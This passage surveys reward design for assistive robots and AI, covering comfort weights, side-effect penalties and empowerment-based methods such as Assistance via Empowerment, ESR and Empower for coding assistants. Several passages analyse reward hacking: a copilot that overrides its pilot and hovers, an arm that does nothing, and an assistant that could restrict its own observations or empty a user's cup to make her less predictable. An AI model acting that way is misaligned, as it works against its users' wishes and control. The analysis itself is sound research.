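One of the six tasks was to lift a person's arm back onto a bed. Policies often used the thin edge of the lifting tool, which pressed hard on the skin and brought a large penalty. All four robots had negative average rewards, between −162 and −228, and the best succeeded in only 8 per cent of trials. Hardly anyone would object to this penalty, but it only marks painful lifts as bad, and the learning algorithm still has to find a painless one.

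When the simulated person also moves, Erickson and colleagues train the person's policy on the same reward as the robot's. This makes it easy for the two to cooperate, but it means comfort always carries the same weight for both.

*Assistax* lets simulated people differ on comfort but keeps some physical targets in the part of the reward that everyone shares. Scratching should use 3 newtons of force at 0.1 metres per second, and toothbrushing 1 newton at the same speed. In one experiment, a robot trained with the five simulated people who cared most about speed and was then tested with 625 others. It still did fairly well on the shared task terms, but its overall performance dropped, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to the new people's comfort preferences. The drop was much smaller when the robot trained with more people or with a random sample.

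A small change in one comfort weight can change what an agent does. Suppose the arm can bring the cup to the mouth by two routes. The direct route takes 60 steps, 10 of them within 15 centimetres of the face. A detour from below takes 80 steps, with only 2 that close. As before, delivery is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, so before any comfort penalty the direct route is worth 5.47 and the detour 4.48. Each step near the face then subtracts a penalty w, which we leave undiscounted for simplicity.

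| Penalty w | Direct route | Detour | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.47 | 4.28 | Takes the direct route |
| 0.15 | 3.97 | 4.18 | Takes the detour |
| 2.50 | −19.53 | −0.52 | Stays where it is |

The choice changes at a weight of about 0.125. A would want the weight below that and B would want it above, although both might agree that an arm near the face is bad. At a weight of 2.5, the arm earns more reward by doing nothing, so neither of them gets a drink. A designer who raises a safety weight out of caution can cause this without noticing, because the arm's safety record will look perfect.

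### Setting weights one room at a time

Weights that work in one room can fail in another. A weight on avoiding a vase has no effect in a room without one, and it may send the arm too close to the user's head if the vase stands beside the user's chair. Designers usually tune a single set of weights until it works in every test room, but a change that fixes the arm's behavior in one room often breaks it in another.

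Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer choose separate weights for each room and then combine them. They treat each set of weights as evidence about one true reward θ. If the weights w_i produce the motion ξ_i in room i, the probability of θ is

P(θ | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ exp(β R(ξ_i; θ)) / Z_i(θ)

with the product taken over all N rooms. R(ξ_i; θ) is the score that the motion would earn if θ were the true reward, and β says how reliably the designer picks good weights. Z_i(θ) adjusts for how well other choices of weights would have done in the same room. A candidate θ becomes more probable when it gives high scores to the motions that the designer was satisfied with. The robot then plans with the average of the probable rewards.

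Sixty people tried this on a simulated robot arm, using sliders to set weights for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Thirty others did a similar task in a grid world. Across the two studies, designing room by room took 51 per cent less time on average. In new environments, it also cut regret (the reward lost by not planning with the true reward) by 70 per cent.

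In follow-up studies in the grid world, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, tuning for one was as hard as tuning for the whole set, and the advantage disappeared. The method clearly saved time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, though it still produced better rewards in those cases.

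Ratner and colleagues showed participants the motion they were supposed to produce, so there was one true reward to find. The method therefore suits terms that users share. It would be a poor way to combine different users' weights, because it would treat two users' conflicting weights as imperfect descriptions of the same reward.

### Leaving later tasks possible

No designer can list everything an arm should avoid breaking. Side-effect terms are meant to cover the unlisted cases by scoring what remains possible after the agent acts. The bonus that Krakovna and colleagues proposed is one such term. In the earlier example, it was 0.83 when the cup was at the end of a row of places on a table and 0.17 when the cup was broken.

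This term needs a weight too. Suppose a second cup stands at the end of the row and blocks the direct route to the user. Knocking it to the floor saves the arm 20 steps, worth about 1.0 in the delivery example, but lowers the bonus for future tasks by 0.67. The arm will break the cup unless the designer gives the bonus a weight of at least about 1.5.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour with a default, such as doing nothing, to remove its reason for taking food from someone about to eat it. If the person would have eaten the food under that default, tasks that need the food no longer count towards the agent's reward.

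Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also compare each action with doing nothing, but they penalise change in either direction:

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i is the value the agent could still obtain if its reward were the i-th of n auxiliary rewards, which can be unrelated to the task. In experiments in a game with complicated, fragile patterns, a single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough to prevent many side effects.

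We can apply the same idea to the row of places by treating each of the six cup positions as an auxiliary goal. Knocking the cup off the end of the table changes the six values by 0.70 on average. Sliding it one place toward the middle changes them by 0.07, and the agent is penalized for that too, even though the move leaves more goals within easy reach. This is a drawback for an assistive agent, because helping someone usually means changing what is possible.

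Both terms also measure what the agent itself could do later. An arm that puts the cup on a high shelf can easily fetch it again, so both terms measure little loss, but User C can no longer reach the cup without asking the arm. To protect her options, the designer has to measure what she can bring about through her own actions, which a reward for empowerment attempts to do.

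## Rewarding the user's control over what happens next

Empowerment measures how much control C loses when the arm moves her cup out of reach, and an agent can compute it without guessing what she wants. This makes it the main candidate for a goal-agnostic reward that does more than prevent accidents.

### Measuring control in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one measure of which situations any animal or robot should prefer, so that nobody had to write a new utility function for each task. They did not have assistance in mind. They argued that sugar is useful to a bacterium, and money to a person, because each gives its owner more options. Good players of the board game Othello similarly look for positions that leave them many possible moves.

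Counting a person's possible actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated actions as a signal sent through the world, like a message on a telephone line, and asked how much of the signal gets through. Mutual information answers that question. If A is the action and S is the state that follows, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

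H(S) is our uncertainty about the state before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose C uses a joystick to send a cup left or right, and pushes each way equally often. If the cup always goes where she sends it, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about its direction before we see her push and none afterwards, so the mutual information between her push and the cup's direction is 1 bit. If a tremor or a faulty joystick sends the cup the wrong way one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If the cup goes the wrong way half the time, the mutual information is zero, although the cup moves as much as before.

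Mutual information also depends on habit. If C always pushes left, it is zero even with a perfect joystick. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the largest value over all the ways she could choose her actions:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | s)

Here p(a) gives the probability of each action, and s is the present state. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel. A can also be a sequence of actions, with S the state after the last one, and the designer chooses how long the sequence is. (A later variant, effective empowerment, leaves out the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour.)

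Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's control, and the same agent tried to increase it. Du and colleagues credit later work, including a 2016 study of computer-controlled companions in games, with bringing in a human partner.

### Which doors to open

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates the doors of a room with a person inside. Doors 2 and 3 lead to different rooms. Door 4 leads to the same room as door 3, and door 1 is too small for the person to get through.

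| Open doors | Places the person can be | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| All four | 3 | 1.58 bits |

If the person wants the room behind door 3, a robot that guesses the goal might open only door 2, while one that maximises empowerment opens both doors and has no reason to touch the others.

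Empowerment doesn't count differences in outcome that are due to chance. If door 2 were the only open door and led at random to one of two rooms, the person could end up in three places, but their empowerment would still be 1 bit, because they would decide only whether to leave. Each extra option also adds less than the one before. The first new room adds 1 bit, the second adds 0.58, and the tenth adds 0.14. An agent rewarded in bits therefore gains most by adding an option for someone who is stuck.

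The values in the table depend on the user's abilities, though not on the user's goal. A child who fits through door 1 might reach a fourth place and have 2 bits of empowerment with all the doors open. Similarly, a cup gives control only to someone who can reach it. An agent can use one formula for everybody, but it needs information about what each person can do.

Computing empowerment also requires deciding which differences matter. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The answer depends on whether we record what the hands feel or only which page is open. Suppose C can put her cup in any of five places on the table, which gives her 2.32 bits. Being able to knock it onto the floor raises this to 2.58 bits, because a broken cup is one more outcome. If the state also records which of eight ways the handle points, and she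 can turn it freely in each place, she gains nearly 3 bits more. Being able to put the cup in a sixth place, close to her mouth, would add about a quarter of a bit. An arm rewarded for her empowerment would therefore get far more reward for letting her turn the handle than for letting her drink, unless the designer left the handle out of the state.

### Adding control to the reward

Du and colleagues call their method Assistance via Empowerment. It adds a bonus to an ordinary reward:

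R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp × E_human(s_h)

Here s_a is the agent's state, s_h is the person's, and E_human is the agent's estimate of the person's empowerment. R_original holds the general terms, such as a penalty for collisions. The weight c_emp is how much other reward one bit of empowerment is worth. For example, suppose opening door 3 adds 0.58 bits but scrapes the robot's hand, which carries a penalty of 1. If the robot counts only that step's reward, it will open the door only if c_emp is above about 1.7.

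The bonus counts only the user's control, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping a user this way can reduce a bystander's control.

In a small grid, the agent can estimate empowerment by sampling what the person might do and counting the different results. This doesn't work for a spacecraft whose position can take any value, and more exact methods are too slow for an agent that has to learn while a person plays. Du and colleagues use a faster substitute. From the current state, the computer simulates ten short flights with random actions and takes the variance of their final positions. Four flights that ended 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres from a wall would have a variance of 5, and four that ended in the same spot would have a variance of 0. On a simulated pendulum whose empowerment was already known, the substitute was highest when the pendulum was balanced upright,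 which is also where empowerment is highest.

The two measures can still disagree. Two rooms 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while three rooms in a row 1 metre apart have a variance of only 0.67, even though they give the person more choice. The variance also increases when outcomes differ by chance, which the person doesn't control. A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave the example of a wheelchair at a busy road. Using the pedestrian crossing almost always ends on the other side, whereas crossing through traffic can end in many ways, so the substitute might favour crossing through traffic. Du and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the method can go wrong when some states are noisier than others.

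Like a reward computed from positions, the bonus is the same whether C or the arm moved the cup. It rewards the arm for putting her in a position to act but doesn't stop the arm from then acting for her, so the reward function still needs a separate term for her wish to steer.

### Freeing a person who is boxed in

Du and colleagues directly compared empowerment with goal inference (estimating the person's goal from their actions) in the grid world where four heavy blocks surround a simulated person. They also tested a version in which two blocks trap the person in a corner. They ran 100 trials with random goals for each method. The numbers in brackets are the average steps to the goal in successful trials.

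| What the assistant used | Person in the centre | Person in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidate goals, including the true one | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Two candidate goals, true one missing | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Every cell as a candidate goal | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| The variance substitute | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
| The true goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

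In the centre, listing every possible goal worked no better than leaving the true goal out. With so many candidates, the assistant often couldn't infer where the person was heading and sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The person then stopped and waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more from their movements and the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. The average of 2.27 steps leaves out these failures. Counting each failure as 1,000 steps raises the average to about 501, compared with 4.8 for empowerment.

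An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment has a reason not to block their way, because that would leave them fewer places to go. It also clears paths the person doesn't need, which takes extra steps. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference works better when a short, correct list of goals is available.

The test suits empowerment rather well because, as another reviewer pointed out, reaching more states directly improved the chance of reaching the goal in both of the paper's tests. When *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the experiment with up to ten blocks, Du and colleagues' method did worse on the harder versions than an assistant that acted at random.

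Homes may be even harder for this approach. *NOPA* compared several helpers on simulated household tasks such as setting a table for three people. The helper that maximised empowerment sped up the tasks only a little, which the paper takes as a sign that a helper has to infer the goal as the person works. That seems plausible, because a person laying a table is rarely trapped. The arrangement they want is also one of thousands, so making more arrangements possible does little to bring it about.

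### Landing with and without the bonus

Du and colleagues then tested the variance bonus on Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues had used. Each copilot received a reward for landing between the flags. Its inputs included the craft's motion and the pilot's last 20 actions, but not the flags' location. One copilot also received the bonus, with c_emp set to 0.001, the best of the values they tried between 0.00001 and 10.

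With simulated pilots, the benefit of the bonus depended on what was wrong with the pilot. One pilot, which took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time, landed correctly in 11.6 per cent of its flights when flying alone. An ordinary copilot lowered this to 8.5 per cent, and the copilot with the bonus raised it to 30.7 per cent. A pilot with slow reactions did about equally well with either copilot, landing correctly in 38.4 per cent of flights without the bonus and 37.3 per cent with it. This may be because wrong key presses mislead a copilot that has to learn from them where to land, whereas keeping the craft steady helps wherever the pilot is going.

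Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 rounds of practice. Du and colleagues varied the order and didn't tell the players how the copilots differed. Both copilots had already trained with the slow simulated pilot and kept learning as each person played. The players landed successfully in 17 per cent of rounds with the ordinary copilot (standard deviation 9 points) and 33 per cent with the one that received the bonus (standard deviation 7 points). A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001).

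The survey answers were less clear. Players rated statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 7, for strong agreement.

| Statement | With bonus | Without | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
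| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The correction multiplies each p-value by seven, the number of statements it covers, because testing many statements will probably produce a difference in one of them by chance. Only the statement about making the task easier remains significant. All the differences favour the bonus, so players may well have felt more in control, but 20 people were too few to show it. When players were asked which copilot they preferred, their average answer was 4.9, in favour of the one with the bonus. The most common answer was 7, but opinions varied widely.

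Players' comments suggest that the bonus worked by teaching the copilot to slow and steady the craft. The copilot also left players less control over the side thrusters, but most of them could work with that. Reddy and colleagues, and Schaff and Walter, had encouraged slow, steady flight by penalising speed and tilt. Here the copilot learned to fly this way from a bonus that includes neither, which is useful when a designer doesn't know what to penalise.

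In the study, adding a small reward for the user's control to a reward for reaching the goal helped people reach it. This doesn't show that a goal-agnostic reward can replace a reward for success, because both copilots were rewarded for landing and could use the pilot's actions to work out where to land. A third reviewer called this a mixture of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented help, which seems right.

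### Goals that close off options

When Du and colleagues set c_emp too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, so the craft never landed. Hovering earned a larger bonus than landing because random actions in the air can take the craft to many different places, while landing ends the game, after which it can't go anywhere.

Suppose landing earns 100, the discount factor is 0.99, and the weighted bonus is w for every step in the air. A copilot that lands gains 100 but gives up all later bonuses, which are worth w / (1 − 0.99) = 100w if we ignore the game's time limit. If w is above 1, hovering therefore earns more than landing, even when the pilot is clearly trying to come down. In the drinking example, too large a penalty near the face made the arm stop helping. Too large a reward for control is arguably worse, because it makes the copilot work against its user.

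One reply is that the copilot looked only a short way ahead. Over a longer period, hovering ends in a crash because a real spacecraft runs out of fuel, whereas a crew that has landed safely can still do a great deal. Stephen Zhao, in an online debate about how much AI safety could rely on empowering people, doubts that any period is right. He argues that an agent looking a short way ahead ignores later options, while one looking far ahead would always have people save their money rather than spend it, because savings keep more options open.

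The problem also arises in cases that don't involve spacecraft. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistive agent to obstruct them for that reason. Zhao's examples include tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. All these people have given up options on purpose. On a smaller scale, C gives up options whenever she drinks, since she can do more with a full cup of water, such as pour or carry it, than with water she has swallowed.

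Choosing a smaller c_emp solved the problem in Lunar Lander because another term rewarded landing, which Du and colleagues could include because every player wanted to land. If R_original only penalizes collisions and spills, no term rewards C's drinking. At any positive c_emp, an arm choosing between two equally safe states will then prefer the one in which C still has a full cup. The designer can avoid this only by knowing something about C's goal, which a goal-agnostic reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

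*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that classic empowerment ignores whether people attain their goals, and adds that it ignores the limits of human reasoning. A control panel with 1,000 buttons that all do different things gives its user about 10 bits of empowerment in principle. A user who can remember only ten of the buttons has about 3.3 bits in practice, but an agent that maximises classic empowerment would still choose this panel over one with 100 clearly labelled buttons. The paper proposes a different measure of human power, which also avoids estimating what people want.

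### Combining control with an estimate of the goal

Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, but leave this to future work. Their grid world suggests one way to combine them. Goal inference was faster when it worked, and when it failed, the person was standing next to a block that covered the goal. An agent that switched to empowerment at that point would move the block, because that gives the person somewhere to go. The agent could therefore infer the goal by default and switch to empowerment when the person seems stuck.

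Zhao describes an agent with two modes, one that increases the person's options and another that infers the goal and helps to reach it. A separate part of the system detects when the person means to commit to something. Zhao is sceptical of this design, and the detector does look like a weak point. A pilot who loses height may be landing or only taking a closer look, and the copilot has to tell which from the same key presses it would use to infer the goal.

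Nobody appears to have published a test of either design. The closest work is probably *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), although it has no empowerment term. Its assistant assigns a probability to each possible goal and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. When the quickest way to the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable, the assistant kept both within reach. An alternative method that sampled one goal from those probabilities and pursued it was less safe in that situation. But in one problem where the assistant misjudged the goal, the expected-cost method failed, while the sampling method sometimes helped.

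In the door example, an empowerment term could protect an option that the agent's list of goals leaves out. Suppose forcing door 2 open gets the person through in 2 minutes but jams door 3 for good. Opening door 2 gently takes 3 minutes and leaves door 3 working, so someone who wants the room behind door 3 can get there in 5 minutes. The agent gives the rooms behind doors 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and counts never arriving as 100 minutes. The expected time is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 100 = 41.2 minutes if it forces door 2 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 minutes if it opens door 2 gently, so it opens the door gently. If its list of goals leaves out the room behind door 3, the expected times are 2 minutes for forcing door 2 and 3 minutes for opening it gently, so the agent forces door 2 and jams door 3. An agent with an empowerment term would also count the 0.58 bits of empowerment that the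 person loses when door 3 jams. With enough weight on that term, it would open door 2 gently even though the room behind door 3 was never on its list.

Rewarding the user's control and inferring the user's goals may overlap more than their names suggest. A blog post, *empowerment assistance* (2025), argues that agents trained on effective empowerment still learn about people's goals, even though those goals aren't part of the reward. To predict how a person's actions will affect later states, such an agent needs some model of how the person behaves, even if that model is only implicit in its policy. If the person acts in pursuit of goals, the model has to reflect those goals.

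## Estimating the user's control at scale

An agent can count the places a person can reach in a room with four doors, but not in a kitchen seen through a camera, where hardly any image occurs twice. Du and colleagues' variance substitute avoids counting but requires a simulator in which the agent can try random actions. Later methods estimate control from records of what people do, so they measure the control people use, which may be much less than the most they could have.

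### The control a person uses

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls this quantity effective empowerment. At each step, it is the mutual information between the person's action a and some later state s⁺, given the present state s:

I(a; s⁺ | s)

Unlike classic empowerment, this involves no maximum, so it depends on how the person and the assistant behave at present.

The delay before s⁺ is random. It ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 it lasts about ten steps on average. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of the user's estimated control over the episode, which gives it a reason to set up situations where the user's actions will matter later. In the grid world with movable blocks, an assistant that maximised only the present step's value did far worse than one that planned ahead. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses a version with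 a fixed delay to measure how much such help harms bystanders.

### Matching actions with their futures

Mutual information is the average of a logarithm:

log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

The ratio divides the probability of the later state given the person's action by its probability when the action is unknown. Suppose C pushes a joystick left or right equally often, and the cup goes where she sends it nine times in ten. When it does, knowing her action raises the probability of the outcome from 0.5 to 0.9, so the score is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. If the cup goes the other way, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the score is log₂ 0.2, or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, which matches the entropy formula's result for this joystick.

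Nobody knows these probabilities for a real kitchen. The paper's method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), learns the ratio with three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a vector:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) takes the state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) takes the same input without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) takes a later state.

Training uses batches of recorded moments, each paired with a state that followed it. The networks learn to give a high inner product (a number that shows how well two vectors line up) to a moment and its own future, and a low one to a moment and another moment's future. This is called contrastive learning. To match moments with futures, the networks have to learn which futures each moment makes more likely. With enough data, φ·ψ approaches the logarithm of P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺), plus a constant, and φ′·ψ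 approaches the same thing without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference:

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(s⁺)

P(s⁺), which would be infeasible to estimate for camera images, cancels, leaving the logarithm we wanted plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. The reward is high when knowing the person's action makes the future easier to predict. ESR alternates between collecting episodes, improving the networks and training the assistant on the latest version of the reward.

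This estimate needs no simulator or list of goals, but it assumes that the assistant can see every action the person takes. A joystick records C's actions exactly, but a robot arm helping someone reach for a cup would first have to work out the person's action from video. ESR also assumes that the person and the assistant observe the same state, and the paper warns that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its reward by doing so. The assistant also learns by trial and error with the person, who has to put up with its mistakes in the meantime.

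### A bound on the user's average reward

Having more control doesn't necessarily get people what they want. The paper therefore proves a link between the two:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Raising the effective empowerment, E, raises a guaranteed minimum for the user's average reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, that reward is at least (e/β)√E, where β is the user's rationality and e is about 2.718. If E is 0.04, the minimum is about 0.27 when β is 2 and about 0.05 when β is 10. The minimum is lowest for the most rational users, which suggests that the bound is loose for them. A low E also does not imply a low reward, because users can do very well while E is close to zero.

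The theorem has four assumptions. The user must be noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value). Every state must be reachable. The horizon must be long enough, meaning γ is close enough to 1, though the theorem gives no threshold. And users' rewards must be spread evenly over all states, so that every state is equally likely to be one that a user wants.

Whether C pushes left now has almost no direct influence on where the cup will be in a thousand steps. In the proof, her push still carries information about that future because it reveals which reward she is pursuing, and so how she will keep acting. The proof bounds effective empowerment by the information a person's actions give about their reward. This fits the suggestion in *empowerment assistance* that agents trained on effective empowerment learn about people's goals anyway.

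The assumption about evenly spread rewards is the hardest to accept. A kitchen has an enormous number of states, and C cares about a few of them. According to the paper, the argument can work for other distributions of rewards, but only with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To write that correction, the designer has to know what people want.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly maximising classic empowerment can serve people who care about few states. In their example, an assistant chooses between two interfaces for a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The first interface blocks every move toward the goals but has seven working switches, all irrelevant to the goals. The person can flip one switch or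 none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second interface freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals, but it allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises classic empowerment therefore chooses the first interface, where the person can't reach any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model carried out their derivations, but this example is small enough to check by hand.

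Effective empowerment measures the control people actually use, which removes much of the problem in the example. If the person's goal fully determines what they do, they ignore the switches, so the first interface has an effective empowerment of 0 bits. The second has 2 bits, because the four equally likely goals lead to four different histories. But a person who can't make progress toward their goal might start flipping switches at random, which could raise the first interface's effective empowerment to 9 bits.

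### Whether unpredictable users earn the assistant more

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the person's action. If someone has two options and picks the same one 99 per cent of the time, their action has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, which limits their effective empowerment at that step however well the controls work. Someone who decides by tossing a coin can have 1 bit. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment may therefore earn more by making its user less predictable.

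Suppose C can take the cup on her left, which holds water, or the one on her right, which is empty. Taking the water is worth 4.6 more to her than taking the empty cup, and β is 1, so she takes the water 99 per cent of the time. The arm can fill the empty cup, which leaves her with two equally good options, or empty the full one, which leaves her with two equally bad options. Either change makes her choose at random and raises the arm's reward from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The theorem doesn't rule out emptying the full cup, because C always wants water and her reward isn't spread evenly over states.

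Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information in a person's actions into information about the person's goal and what they call goal-blind influence, which comes from randomness that the goal doesn't explain. When C picks between two empty cups, the whole bit is goal-blind influence. Goal-blind influence is zero for a person whose goal fully determines their actions, so the assistant can't earn anything by making them dither. The worry therefore concerns noisy users. The theorem assumes that users are noisy, and the users of a wheelchair arm probably would be.

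The problem may also be smaller for an assistant that serves many people. If user A always pushes left and user B always pushes right, an assistant that can't tell them apart sees both actions as equally likely, so it already gets the full bit of reward without disturbing either user's habits. An assistant that has trained for months with one person of settled habits has more to gain by disturbing them. No published experiment has tested directly for this behaviour.

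### A kitchen with simulated cooks

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested ESR in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human, a program that imitated recorded play, picked up ingredients and cooked them, while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around. The experiment compared ESR with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward from behaviour, Du and colleagues' method, and an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the average score in each kitchen layout.

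| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest score in all three layouts. In the Cramped Room it scored almost 18 times as much as Du and colleagues' method, but that comparison overstates its advantage, because a random assistant outscored both older methods there. ESR's gains over the random assistant were real but much smaller, at 21 per cent in the first layout, 40 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the third. The weak results for reward inference are also little evidence about goal inference in general, since the paper tested only one such algorithm, and it was no better than random in two of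 the three layouts.

In the Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot before adding one to the same pot, even when another pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead is appealing in a helper, but a cook who hadn't noticed the other pot might have preferred the assistant to finish it.

In the grid world with two blocks, ESR eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but took longer to learn. With five or more blocks, ESR did much better. None of these experiments involved a real person, which the paper lists among its limitations. A simulated cook doesn't get annoyed or change its habits when the assistant behaves oddly, so the results can't show whether ESR would unsettle its users.

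### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to coding assistants and tested the result on people. They object that existing assistants suggest a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to spend time repairing in the one part where the assistant guessed wrong. They wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

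The Empower method starts with finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a short piece of text) that follows. It then keeps the longest continuation whose improbability stays below a threshold η, and trains the assistant to suggest only that continuation. The improbability in bits is −log₂ of the continuation's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The following hypothetical example has four tokens and a threshold of 1 bit.

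| Token | Its probability | Product so far | Improbability in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.684 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.205 | 2.28 |

The fourth token takes the total past 1 bit, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and stop.

Entropy again sets an upper limit on empowerment. A predictable token has little entropy, so writing it gives the programmer little effective empowerment, and the assistant may as well write it. But an unpredictable token may not matter either. A programmer can call a variable `total`, `result` or `s` without changing what the program does, yet the assistant may stop before the name just as it would before a choice between two algorithms.

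Empower at least gives the assistant no incentive to make programmers unpredictable. It learns from programs that were already written, so training can't change how the people who wrote them behaved. It also doesn't require ratings or rewards from users.

In a double-blind study, eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with Empower, and the other was the original model with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

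| Measure | Empower | Original model, capped | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.012 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 | |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | |

The preference for Empower corresponds to 14 people out of 18, which is clear for such a small group. The reported p-value matches a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give about 0.03). The acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher with Empower, but the tiny p-value for that difference is roughly what we get by treating all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent, when they came from only 18 people. The higher rate also reflects fewer suggestions. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions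 per person with Empower and 21 without it. People seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less and gave them less to delete, but the reported measures don't show whether they solved the problems any faster.

The simulated experiments measured success as the share of 554 competition problems solved. A second language model played the programmer, and in each round it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens itself. The table compares Empower with the best of the alternatives, which were the original models and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

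| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Standard errors are about one to two percentage points, so five of the six gains are convincing. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over a trained baseline. In the full results, the improvement over an assistant trained on 20-token continuations ranges from 31 to 191 per cent, so the abstract's figure roughly matches the largest improvement, not the average. Empower also came first in all six comparisons on a score that deducts points for each token the programmer has to read or write.

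Llama-3.3-70B, acting as the programmer, accepted 54 to 60 per cent of suggestions from the original models capped at ten tokens and 32 to 49 per cent of Empower's, but it solved fewer problems with the capped models. Short suggestions are easy to accept even when they don't help much, which is a reason to give the acceptance rate in the human study less weight than people's stated preference.

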